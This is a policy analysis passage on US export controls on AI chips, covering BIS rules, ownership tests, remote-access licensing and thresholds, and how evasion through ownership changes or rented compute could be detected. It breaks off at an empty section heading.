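# Detecting evasion of export controls on AI compute through changes in ownership or access

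## What the controls restrict and what counts as evasion

The United States controls who may obtain the most powerful AI chips. Developers install these chips, most of them designed by Nvidia, by the thousand in data centres to train and run large AI models. Companies in China, and companies elsewhere with a Chinese parent, generally need the US government's permission to buy them. The familiar way to get around that requirement is smuggling, in which someone buys chips for a permitted country and sends them on. But a restricted company can also buy a firm that already holds the chips, or rent time on them over a network, without any chip crossing a border. Whether the authorities can discover such arrangements soon enough to matter depends first on what the rules forbid.

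The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under powers that Congress granted mainly in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The EAR cover exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and "in-country transfers", which are changes of user or use within a single foreign country. They apply to covered goods wherever they are, so they can bind a foreign firm that has never dealt with an American one. A licence is BIS's permission for a given transaction. BIS announces in advance whether it will review each class of application with a presumption of approval, case by case, or with a presumption of denial, which for most applicants amounts to a ban.

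The stated reasons for the controls are military. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes advanced chips as critical to weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and high-tech surveillance, partly because AI models trained on them can improve the design and use of all three. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds cyber-espionage, algorithmic theft and disinformation. The concern in both documents is what a rival can compute, and possessing the chips is only the usual way to gain that capability.

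To decide which chips are powerful enough to control, the rules use total processing performance, or TPP. In simplified form:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

Nvidia's H100, the chip that analysts commonly use as a unit, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of a little under 16,000. This is consistent with The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites an estimate that 12 million TPP, a threshold in the newest rule, equals about 750 H100s. Dividing a TPP total by 16,000 gives a rough count of H100-equivalents, but this conversion ignores memory. The later H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory, which makes it better at running large models, so some of the rules set a separate limit on memory speed.

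### The rules from October 2022 to November 2026

BIS issued the first of these controls on 7 October 2022, restricting exports of advanced chips, and of computers containing them, to China. The October 2023 rule, in force from 17 November, extended the licence requirement to more countries. It also required a licence for exports to buyers elsewhere if the buyer or its ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of ownership, had its headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. An address in Singapore, for example, no longer exempted a buyer whose ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. BIS reminded exporters of this in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

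On 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have created a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers, and controlled the weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) of some advanced models. In May 2025 the Trump administration's BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, and during that period a company could not determine its obligations from the text alone. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes continuing uncertainty over parts of the rule that had only written down earlier BIS guidance.

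BIS next loosened its policy on some chips exported from the United States to users in China and Macau. From 15 January 2026, it would consider these exports case by case instead of presuming to deny them, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2026). The change covered chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, which include Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The presumption of denial remained for exports to a Chinese company's subsidiary in, say, Malaysia, so the same group could have a better chance of getting a licence for chips in Shanghai than for identical chips in Kuala Lumpur.

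The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule and introduced a licence requirement for data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to restricted companies. It also required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for US-headquartered recipients that depends on reporting to BIS. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from circumventing existing restrictions through remote computing in third countries. The rule uses "super intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence" because an executive order changed the official term.

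### Knowledge and red flags

An exporter cannot see everything a customer will do with a chip, so several of these requirements, including the new one on data centres, depend on what the exporter knows. The EAR's definition of "knowledge", as quoted in BIS notices, covers both positive knowledge that a circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Investigators may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or wilful avoidance of facts. A seller who guesses the truth and deliberately avoids confirming it therefore has knowledge in the legal sense.

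The definition does not say what percentage counts as a high probability. BIS's *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2006) recounts a 2004 proposal to substitute "more likely than not" and add a "reasonable person" test, but the high-probability wording is still in force. A seller who privately puts the chance that a buyer is a front at 55 per cent would have had knowledge under the proposed wording, but a lawyer could dispute that under the present one. The standard is still strict enough to cost companies money. NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant Sized Penalties* (2025) describes a $140 million resolution of July 2025 over exports to China by a maker of chip-design software, in which the BIS settlement depended on what the company had reason to know.

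A red flag is an abnormal circumstance suggesting that goods may be going to an improper user, use or destination. The examples in BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* include a customer with little business background, an order that does not fit the buyer's trade, a freight forwarder named as the final destination, and, for advanced computing items, uncertainty about who the ultimate owner or user will be. A seller who learns of a red flag must inquire, and may proceed with the sale if the explanation is satisfactory. Otherwise, the seller should refrain from the sale or report the facts to BIS. A seller who goes ahead anyway risks being treated as having had "knowledge" of any violation that follows.

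Although a seller may not shut out information, which BIS calls self-blinding and usually treats as an aggravating factor, it has no duty to verify what a customer says unless there is a red flag or a specific rule requires it. Sellers therefore cannot be expected to catch every front company. One with a plausible business, proper financing and a sensible delivery address may raise no red flags, and the chips can then reach a restricted company without any breach by the seller.

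### Location, ownership and access

A control on chips can depend on where a chip is, who owns or controls the company holding it, or who uses it. In ordinary trade, a company buys computers, installs them on its own premises and uses them, so the three coincide. A data centre, however, can be in one country, have its owner in another and serve users in a third. The first row below describes a hypothetical data centre in Portugal with 2,000 H100s, which belongs to a local firm and serves European drug companies. Each later row changes only one of these three facts.

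| | Where the chips are | Who owns the firm that holds them | Who uses them |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Portugal | Portuguese investors | European drug companies |
| After a move | China | Portuguese investors | European drug companies |
| After a share sale | Portugal | A company headquartered in China | European drug companies |
| After a new rental contract | Portugal | Portuguese investors | A company headquartered in China |

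Export controls were designed for cases like the move. Taking the servers from one country to another is a reexport, and reexporting H100s to China requires a licence even if the drug companies keep logging in as before. In actual smuggling the owner and the user change as well, but the example keeps them fixed to isolate the location. Customs officers, freight companies and anyone who visits the half-empty building in Portugal might notice the move.

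The share sale leaves no such trace. The same staff run the same machines at the same address, but the firm's ultimate parent is now in a restricted country, and any chips the firm orders from abroad after the sale need a licence. The status of the 2,000 chips already in the building is less clear, because the regulations cover exports, reexports and transfers, and a sale of shares is not obviously any of these. BIS issued a separate rule in September 2025, the Affiliates Rule, for firms owned by companies on its lists of restricted parties, but that rule is suspended until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

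The rental contract does not alter even the company register, only a customer account. Under the November 2026 rule, a change from a permitted to a prohibited use of installed chips counts as an in-country transfer, so the Portuguese operator could need a licence even though it exported nothing and perhaps had no part in importing the chips. The evidence of such a change is in the operator's contracts and usage records, which outsiders seldom have a right to see.

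### Violation, lawful avoidance and licensed sale

A restricted company may obtain advanced compute by breaking the rules, by using a route the rules do not cover, or by getting permission. Only the first involves a violation to detect, but all three add to the computing power that the controls are meant to limit.

The EAR define violations broadly. BIS's *Part 764*, the enforcement chapter, makes it unlawful to carry out, aid or attempt a prohibited transaction, or to buy, store, use, finance or service an item knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with it. False statements, concealment of material facts and any action taken "with intent to evade" the regulations are violations in themselves. Wilful offenders face up to 20 years in prison and fines of up to $1 million. A statement made to BIS or in an export document remains a continuing representation,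 and whoever made it must notify the agency when a material fact changes. A firm that described its owners in a licence application and was later sold may therefore commit a violation by not reporting the sale.

Lawful avoidance defeats the purpose of a control without breaking any rule in force at the time. The clearest example is stockpiling before a rule takes effect. In its 2023 rule, BIS explained that it had not given companies six months to prepare for the 2022 controls because the delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for future supercomputers. Those purchases would have been legal, so investigators could not have detected them as offences.

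The boundary can be uncertain, as with chips rented abroad. From late 2023 companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but it appeared that they could rent them in other countries, and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links the growth of data centres in South-East Asia to that opening. BIS had encouraged this reading by publishing advice that providing computing capacity fell outside the EAR because the provider ships nothing to the user, as the law firm WilmerHale recalls in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In the November 2026 rule, however, the agency said that its 2023 controls had already required a licence for some of these arrangements, for instance where a restricted company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Morrison Foerster call the agency's claims about past deployments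 contestable, which seems fair given its earlier advice.

The dispute affects counts of evasion. Suppose a data centre imported chips in 2024 to rent 60 per cent of their capacity to a Chinese company. A researcher listing violations in 2025 would probably have left it out. Under BIS's present reading it belongs on the list, as an undetected case if nobody investigated it at the time. Adding it as an undetected case would lower the measured detection rate, even though nothing about the data centre had changed. Anyone estimating how much evasion goes undiscovered therefore has to state which version of the rules they are applying, and to which dates.

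Licensed sales are made openly, and BIS can attach conditions to them. For H200-class chips going to China, the January 2026 rule requires, among other things, a test by an independent laboratory in the United States, screening by the recipient to keep out unauthorised remote users, and a list of remote users connected with China and seven other countries. It also limits total shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States. If a company shipped 400,000 H200s to US customers, this limit would allow up to 200,000 more to go to China and Macau, each equivalent to about one H100 by TPP, though BIS may approve far fewer. A country's total stock of advanced chips is therefore poor evidence of smuggling unless the licensed chips are subtracted first.

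### Completion, detection and interception

Enforcers can find an offence without stopping it. To stop it, they have to act before completion, the point at which a restricted company gains working control or use of the compute.

A diversion is complete when the chips reach the restricted buyer, which may be weeks after the violation began. Under the EAR, a company that discovers its own violation normally notifies BIS in writing and then has 180 days to deliver a full account. But if goods have left the country unlicensed and might still be kept from unauthorised hands, BIS tells the company to make contact promptly, without waiting to write. A share sale is normally complete at closing, when the buyer takes control. The parties often sign weeks or months earlier, and a government that learns of the deal in between can try to block it. The government is in a worse position after closing,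 but the chips are still in the Portuguese building, where a court or regulator can reach them as it could not if they were already in China.

Rented access has no comparable date. Use begins with the customer's first job and accumulates for as long as the contract lasts. If a restricted company rents 1,000 H100s for two years, it has contracted for 24,000 chip-months of computing. If the authorities discover the arrangement and end it after three months, the customer has used 3,000 chip-months and lost the other 21,000, or 87.5 per cent of the total. By contrast, discovering a smuggled delivery of 1,000 chips to China three months after it arrived would probably prevent very little. The percentage can overstate what enforcement achieved, however, because a customer that needed only those three months to train a particular model keeps the model.

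Detection, then, is discovery at any time, including in an indictment years afterwards. Interception is discovery early enough to prevent completion, and it has to leave time to act:

time to discovery + time to respond < time to completion

If a shipment takes 20 days to reach a restricted buyer, an official who learns of it on day 15 and needs ten more days to have it held will detect the diversion but be too late to stop it. When the buyer rents compute instead, each month of use has its own deadline, so an official who discovers the rental late may still be able to stop use in later months.

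Counts of prosecutions and seizures miss some of the cases in which the controls worked best. A salesperson who notices a red flag, gets no good explanation for it and turns down the order may have stopped a diversion before anything shipped, but no penalty follows and there is usually no public notice.

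## How a change of ownership can put chips in restricted hands

A company outside China may need a licence for advanced chips because of who owns it, and BIS has written two tests of ownership. The headquarters test, which dates from November 2023, is based on where the company or its ultimate parent has its head office. The Affiliates Rule, which BIS published in September 2025 and suspended six weeks later, is based on how much of the company belongs to parties on a US government list. A company can fall under only one of the tests, and a company that Chinese interests control in practice may fall under neither.

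### The headquarters test

BIS repeated in its guidance of 31 May 2026 that the licence requirement covers any buyer that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Country Group D:5 or Macau, wherever abroad it takes delivery. A Malaysian subsidiary of a Shenzhen company therefore needed a licence for chips that an independent Malaysian firm could buy without one until November 2026. The requirement applies even if the US government has not listed the parent and the subsidiary does not intend to pass anything on to it. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirms that the requirement also covers computers and other products containing the chips.

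The test is easy to apply to a wholly owned subsidiary but harder to apply when ownership is split among several shareholders, because the guidance does not define "headquartered" or set a percentage at which a shareholder becomes a parent. BIS applies the requirement only to destinations outside the United States, so a Chinese group's American subsidiary can take delivery of chips in Texas without an export.

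Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the November 2026 rule replaced the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licensing requirement. The section numbers in the May guidance refer to the older text. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) describes the new controls as an expansion of existing controls, including the headquarters requirement.

### The dispute over overseas subsidiaries

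For about a year, some companies had reason to doubt that the headquarters test still applied to the most powerful chips. BIS first placed the test in a section of the regulations on restricted end users. The Diffusion Rule then moved it, for those chips, to another section as part of a new worldwide requirement. So when BIS promised in May 2025 not to enforce the Diffusion Rule, the test for those chips was in text that the rule had added.

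According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington on 29 May 2026. It argued that the administration's decisions had in effect let Chinese companies obtain the most advanced chips. BIS published its guidance two days later, on a Sunday.

The agency says there was never a gap. It argues that the headquarters test was older than the Diffusion Rule, so the promise not to enforce covered only the requirements that the Diffusion Rule had added, and exporters should have kept applying for licences. Tech Times, relaying a Bloomberg report, says government officials were less sure, though, and argued among themselves that week over whether their own policy had accidentally opened a loophole. (Tech Times puts the gap at nearly 18 months, but the guidance came only a little over 12 months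 after the May 2025 announcement.) Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, called the situation "a HUGE problem" and pointed out that BIS had still not made clear whether it was enforcing a separate rule on the checks that TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, must make on orders for AI chips.

BIS seems to have the stronger legal argument, because declining to enforce a provision does not repeal it, and the text remained in the regulations throughout. The non-enforcement policy also had a procedural defect. Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, had just found that BIS had not given Congress and the head of the audit office the notices that the policy required. But a seller who shipped to a Chinese-owned firm in Malaysia in late 2025 would have a reasonable defence against a charge of wilful violation,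 since government officials could not agree on what the policy meant.

The number of chips that went to such buyers is highly uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* (2026) relays a South China Morning Post report that some Chinese AI firms had bought advanced chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. The quantity was unknown, but one unnamed source thought it was probably in the hundreds of thousands. The Tom's Hardware headline applies that figure to chips, while the body applies it to servers. An AI server commonly holds eight chips, so the two readings differ about eightfold. The article also suggests that the purchases could explain a 366 per cent increase in shipments of AI chips to Malaysia, but a national import figure does not record who owned the importers.

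An anonymous person's guess, reported second-hand and in uncertain units, is not a basis for an estimate, but it could be checked. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, 200,000 chips would cost $6 billion, too much to disappear from the sellers' accounts. Buyers who believed their purchases were lawful also had little reason to hide their parent companies. If sales on this scale took place, BIS could probably find many of them by asking Nvidia, AMD and their distributors for customer lists.

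Finding the sales would not by itself take the chips out of use. BIS said that, until further notice, its guidance did not require "bona fide operators" of data centres to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing items they already had, if their activities were otherwise consistent with the EAR. In *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026), Hogan Lovells interprets this as covering data centres that may have received chips without a valid licence. Baker McKenzie notes that BIS did not define a bona fide operator and that the term could cover several kinds of business in the industry. The firm advises operators to reassess their obligations before taking on new customers, adding capacity or changing their services.

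### The Affiliates Rule

The Affiliates Rule applies to a different set of owners, most importantly companies on the Entity List. BIS uses this list for foreign parties that it has reasonable cause to believe are involved in, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved in, activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. Before the rule, BIS followed what it called a "legally distinct" standard. A listed company's restrictions also applied to its branches, at least those in the same country, but not to separately incorporated subsidiaries unless BIS listed them too.

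BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) replaced this standard with a percentage. The restrictions on a listed company extend to any foreign company that listed parties own "directly or indirectly, individually or in aggregate, 50 percent or more". The same applies to owners on BIS's list of military end users and to certain parties under Treasury sanctions. The calculation starts at the top of the chain and works down:

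counted stake = shares held by listed parties + shares held by companies that the rule already covers

If the counted stake is at least 50 per cent, the rule covers the company, and that company's stakes in other companies count in full at the next level. In BIS's example, one listed company owns 35 per cent of Company C and another owns 15 per cent. Their stakes total 50 per cent, so the rule covers Company C. Company C owns half of Company D, so the rule covers Company D too, although the listed companies' combined economic interest in it is only 25 per cent. If the owners are subject to different restrictions, the strictest apply, even if the owner subject to them holds the smaller stake.

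A seller that knows a customer has a listed owner must find out what percentage that owner holds. If it cannot, it needs a licence or an applicable exception before going ahead. Liability is strict, so a seller that ships to a covered company without a licence commits a violation even if it did not know about the ownership, and its knowledge affects only the size of the penalty.

The rule took effect on 29 September 2025 and was in force for six weeks. After a trade agreement between the United States and China, BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended it for a year from 10 November, and the legally distinct standard returned. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026. That day, the Federal Register published BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which moved the end date to 10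 January 2027, in line with an extension of the trade arrangement. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) points out that BIS has neither withdrawn nor revised the rule, so it will take effect again after that date unless the agency acts again.

The suspension of the Affiliates Rule matters less for advanced chips than for other goods. An overseas subsidiary wholly owned by a listed Chinese company still needs a licence for H100s because its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. For chips, the rule would mainly extend the licence requirement to companies in which several listed shareholders together hold half the shares but none is the parent, and to companies whose listed owner is headquartered outside the D:5 countries.

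### One chain of ownership under both tests

Suppose Douro Data, an invented company, runs the Portuguese data centre described earlier, which has 2,000 H100s, and wants to order more chips. Harbour, a holding company headquartered in Singapore, owns 55 per cent of Douro, and Portuguese investors own the rest. The result of each test depends on who owns Harbour.

In the simplest case, Willow, a Hangzhou company that is on no US list, owns all of Harbour. Willow is then Douro's ultimate parent through Harbour, and because Willow has its headquarters in China, the new chips need a licence. The Affiliates Rule would not apply, because none of the owners is a listed party.

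Suppose two listed Chinese companies, Lotus and Pine, own 40 and 20 per cent of Harbour, and many small Singaporean investors share the other 40. The two listed companies' stakes total 60 per cent, so the Affiliates Rule would cover Harbour. Harbour's 55 per cent of Douro would then count in full, so the rule would also cover Douro, although the two listed companies have a claim on only 33 per cent of Douro's profits (60 per cent of 55 per cent). The headquarters test gives no clear answer. Lotus is the largest shareholder and may well control Harbour's board, which would make it the parent in substance. A lawyer for Douro could reply that Harbour, in Singapore, is the top of the ownership chain because no shareholder has a majority.

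If Lotus holds 30 per cent of Harbour, Pine holds 19 and a Singaporean company holds the remaining 51, the listed companies' combined stake is 49 per cent and the Affiliates Rule no longer covers Harbour. The counted stake in Douro, which is held through Harbour, therefore falls from 55 per cent to zero, although the listed companies' economic interest falls only from 33 per cent to about 27. The headquarters test probably does not cover Douro either, because its chain of majority owners leads to Singapore. A seller who knew about Lotus and Pine still could not simply ship, because BIS treats a significant minority stake held by a listed party as a red flag.

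Finally, suppose that Lotus owns no shares in Douro. It has lent Douro the money for its servers, can veto Douro's choice of managers and customers under the loan agreement, and has reserved most of the computing power for itself. Lotus has more say over these chips than it had with 30 per cent of Harbour, but its counted stake is zero. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* reports that, according to BIS, the rule does not cover companies that listed parties control without owning half, although signs of control are a red flag. The May guidance also leaves open whether a lender with such powers could count as an "ultimate parent" under the headquarters test.

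| Who stands behind Douro | Headquarters test | Affiliates Rule, if in force |
|---|---|---|
| Willow (unlisted, Hangzhou) owns all of Harbour | Licence needed | Not covered |
| Lotus and Pine (both listed) own 60% of Harbour | Unclear | Covered |
| Lotus and Pine own 49% of Harbour | Probably not covered | Not covered, but a red flag |
| Lotus controls Douro through a loan and contracts | Unclear | Not covered, but a red flag |

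Other provisions can still apply to the last two arrangements. ArentFox Schiff cite BIS's warning about General Prohibition 10, which bans dealings connected with a known violation. A seller with reason to know that Douro is a front for Lotus may not supply Douro, whatever the ownership percentages. But this depends on what the seller knows, and loan agreements are private, so the seller may not see them.

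### Changes after the chips are installed

Both tests are easiest to apply when someone is about to ship something. But ownership can change years after delivery, and whether that change needs a licence depends heavily on its legal form.

The clearest case is a sale of the machines themselves. If Douro, while still Portuguese-owned, sells its 2,000 H100s to the Portuguese subsidiary of a Shanghai company, the servers have a new holder even if they stay in the same racks. The sale is an in-country transfer and needs a licence under the headquarters requirement, which, according to Legal 500, already covered such transfers worldwide before November 2026.

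The Shanghai company could instead buy Douro and gain control of the same machines. Neither the May guidance nor BIS's June answer settles whether such a sale requires a licence for chips that are already installed. One can argue that it does, because the end user has become a company to which nobody could have exported the chips without a licence. The opposing argument is that Douro is still the same legal person and still holds the chips, so there has been no export, reexport or transfer. The second argument fits the wording better. It would be much weaker if the takeover had been agreed before Douro ordered the chips, because BIS applies the test to items that are "for" a company with a Chinese parent, and an order placed with the takeover in mind could meet that description.

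Any chips Douro orders from abroad after the sale need a licence, whatever the status of those already installed, and use of the installed chips may need one too. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), Douro must obtain authorisation if it begins to supply more than 12 million TPP, or about 750 of its 2,000 H100s, to companies with a Chinese parent. If the new owner keeps the European drug companies as customers and collects the profits, the sale has not given a restricted company the chips' computing power, although the owner could change the customers later.

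Smaller changes among shareholders usually have no immediate legal effect. A Chinese fund that buys 10 per cent of Douro gets a share of its profits and perhaps some influence, but does not become its parent. If the Affiliates Rule returns, however, a small change could bring a company under the rule by raising the listed parties' combined stake to 50 per cent, even if none of them buys any shares. Suppose Lotus and Pine hold 49 of Harbour's 100 shares, and Harbour buys back two shares from its Singaporean owner and cancels them. Lotus and Pine now hold 49 of 98 shares, exactly half. The rule would cover Harbour and Douro from that day, and a supplier relying on a check made the month before would be liable for its next shipment. The legal position of the chips already in Portugal would again be uncertain, because crossing the threshold is not itself a transaction in chips.

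A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that transfers of advanced chips within Malaysia, or within any of the four other countries singled out by the November 2026 rule, now need a licence even when neither party has any connection with China. A Malaysian firm that sells its servers to another Malaysian firm must therefore apply for a licence, which lets BIS examine the buyer before the sale is completed. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) notes that the exemption for US-headquartered companies extends to their subsidiaries. If a Malaysian company bought an American operator in Malaysia, the operator would presumably lose this exemption for later shipments, so even a takeover by an unrestricted company could change what a supplier must do.

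### The case for and against ownership tests

The main argument for testing ownership is that a company can choose where its subsidiaries are based far more easily than it can change its owners. BIS gave this as a reason for the Affiliates Rule. Under the legally distinct standard, a listed company could set up a new subsidiary that was not itself restricted. BIS would then have to identify the subsidiary and publish a rule listing it, after which the company could create another.

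Corporate records show that some companies form new subsidiaries after being listed. Kharon, a firm that sells ownership research, found that the Chinese chip designer Biren formed two after BIS listed it and several affiliates in October 2023. A year and a half later, neither faced US restrictions. Zhipu, an AI developer, formed a wholly owned subsidiary barely five weeks after its own listing, with paid-in capital of 450 million yuan (about $63 million) and some of the same leaders. Kharon has a commercial interest in rules that require ownership checks, and it does not show that any of these subsidiaries bought controlled goods. Companies also form subsidiaries for ordinary business reasons. The examples are better evidence of a weakness in the Entity List than of a way to get the most advanced chips, such as H100s, because a company with a Chinese parent needed a licence for those whether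 or not BIS had listed it.

Sellers bear most of the burden of ownership tests. Before the Affiliates Rule, an exporter could check a name against the government's Consolidated Screening List. BIS acknowledged that under the rule this list would no longer be complete, and that checking owners would take more time and money, especially for private companies that publish little. It expected only 245 additional licence applications a year, but that figure excludes the far larger number of customers whom sellers would have to check and find acceptable. BIS replied that exporters should already be doing this work, because the Treasury has long applied a 50 per cent rule to parties under its sanctions. This is partly right, but the Treasury's list contains different names, so sellers must check each chain of ownership against another set of owners. ArentFox Schiff ask how much research BIS expects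 from a seller who has no sign of a problem, and what the agency will do with an application if it cannot establish the percentages either. They hope that a small exporter could satisfy BIS with the results of a public internet search.

Any fixed percentage also gives companies a reason to keep shareholdings just below it. BIS has some protection against this, because it can add a company to the Entity List whatever its ownership, and the red flag for minority stakes obliges sellers to look more closely. It also asked for comments on a lower threshold, though it did not consider the comments on the rule when it extended the suspension. A threshold of 25 per cent would catch Lotus and Pine at 49 per cent, but it would also cover many companies in which a listed party is a passive investor, and shareholders could then hold 24 per cent. A test of actual control would fit the purpose of the rules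 better and would reach the lender in the Douro example, but sellers would find it harder to apply. They can sometimes find a shareholding in a public register, but they can seldom see a loan agreement or a private promise about how someone will vote.

The headquarters test is vague enough for companies to exploit, even though it has no percentage threshold to stay below. A group that moves its head office from Shanghai to Singapore, while its founders, engineers and main customers remain in China, can argue that it is now headquartered in Singapore. BIS could dispute that, but it has not published the criteria it would use to decide. In the meantime, a seller would have to either refuse a customer that may be entitled to buy or risk an unlicensed export.

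## How remote access can stand in for owning chips

A company that needs computing power for an AI model can rent it instead of buying chips. It signs a contract with a cloud provider, logs in to the provider's servers over the internet, uploads its data and software, and downloads the results. Small customers pay by the hour, while large ones may reserve thousands of chips for years. Some rent "bare-metal" servers, which are whole machines without the provider's usual management software, and so control almost everything except the building and the power supply.

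Restricted companies began renting chips soon after the first controls. CSIS's *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls* cites a Financial Times report that iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company that could not lawfully buy Nvidia's A100 chips, could still use them through cloud providers. The contracts have since become much larger. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, describes a Shanghai start-up, INF Tech, that used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, in an Indonesian data centre. In December 2025 the Chinese technology group Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell B200s.

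### What each party knows about the customer

Several businesses can stand between the chips and the person using them. Suppose a building owner leases space, power and cooling to an operator, which installs 1,000 H100s. The operator rents them all to a reseller in Singapore, whose customer is a software firm with a parent company in Shenzhen.

| Party | Usually knows | May not know |
|---|---|---|
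| Building owner | Which operator leases the space, and how much electricity it uses | Who rents the servers |
| Operator | The reseller's identity, and how many chips it has reserved and for how long | Who the reseller's customers are, and what they run |
| Reseller | The software firm's name, address and payment details | Who ultimately owns the firm, and what it runs |

Only the software firm knows the whole arrangement. The operator could ask the reseller for its customers' names, but resellers have a commercial reason to withhold them, because the operator could then approach those customers directly. Checks on the final customer can also fail because, as Tan notes, shell companies can hide a customer's owners and virtual private networks can disguise where it connects from.

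### Why renting was generally lawful

In the advisory opinion mentioned earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) reasoned that a customer who rents computing time receives no goods, software or technology, only the results of running its own data and programs. The agency reaffirmed this position in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Similarly, the agency considered that a company exported nothing when it let foreigners run a program on its American server, provided they could not download the program.

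The chips were still subject to the EAR when someone shipped them to the data centre. If that shipment needed a licence, BIS could have granted it on the condition that the operator not rent to restricted companies. Tan observes that the agency had not historically used this power. Other laws, such as sanctions on a named customer, could rule out a particular contract, but an unsanctioned Chinese company could rent openly.

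### What section 744.24 requires

Section 744.24 of the EAR, which BIS created in the November 2026 rule, requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips, or servers containing them, to certain data centres outside the United States. It applies to those that provide, or will provide, restricted companies with access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", the combined rating of the chips involved. The section does not forbid renting to these companies. No licence exceptions apply, but BIS reviews applications case by case, as National Law Review explains, so it has not committed to refusing them.

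The requirement applies only if the person supplying the chips has "knowledge" of this use at the time. Knowledge is defined as usual, but a seller must now make checks even when it sees no red flag. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), the new section requires the seller to obtain "sufficient information" about how the data centre screens its own customers, including their ownership or control links to restricted countries. If the data centre cannot or will not provide this information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the matter before shipping.

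This makes it harder for a seller to benefit from not asking, but it is less effective against customers who lie. A data centre can answer all of the seller's questions honestly and still pass on a false declaration of ownership. The seller then probably has no knowledge and commits no violation.

Holland & Knight point out that the screening has to cover control as well as ownership, which seems broader than the headquarters test. A data centre would then have to look for arrangements like the loan through which Lotus controlled Douro in the earlier example. It is less certain whether supplying such a customer needs a licence, because the licence requirement still refers to the customer's headquarters and ultimate parent.

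### The threshold in numbers of chips

The H100's rating is more precisely 15,832 TPP (989.5 × 16), which puts the threshold at:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96 chips

Access to more than 757 H100s therefore exceeds the threshold. National Law Review approximated the ratings below from manufacturers' performance figures.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | 12 million ÷ TPP | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
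|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757.96 | 758 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 333.3 | 334 |
| B300 (Blackwell) | 54,000 | 222.2 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 4.6 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 3.1 | 4 |

These counts use the official rating, which is based on a chip's ordinary "dense" speed. Manufacturers often advertise the speed for "sparse" calculations, which skip zeros and are nominally twice as fast. Anyone who used the sparse figure by mistake would put the threshold at 379 H100s. The rating also uses whichever number format gives the highest result. The B300 is rated higher than the B200 because it is faster at 4-bit arithmetic, but the two are roughly level for 16-bit work. A customer doing 16-bit work would therefore reach the threshold with about a third less useful capacity on B300s than on B200s.

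WilmerHale call the threshold notably low. The Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s. But 757 H100s are still a lot of computing power for an AI developer. TPP measures speed, so on a literal reading the length of the contract does not matter, and a customer needs a licence to use 758 chips for a day but not to use 757 for a year. If those 757 chips ran at 40 per cent of their rated speed, a plausible assumption for training, they would perform about 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations in the year, just short of the 10²⁵ at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

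The large contracts that Tan describes are far above the threshold. If INF Tech's chips were B200s, their aggregate TPP was about 83 million, nearly seven times the threshold. Tencent's 15,000 chips total 540 million, 45 times the threshold.

### Linked sites and separate providers

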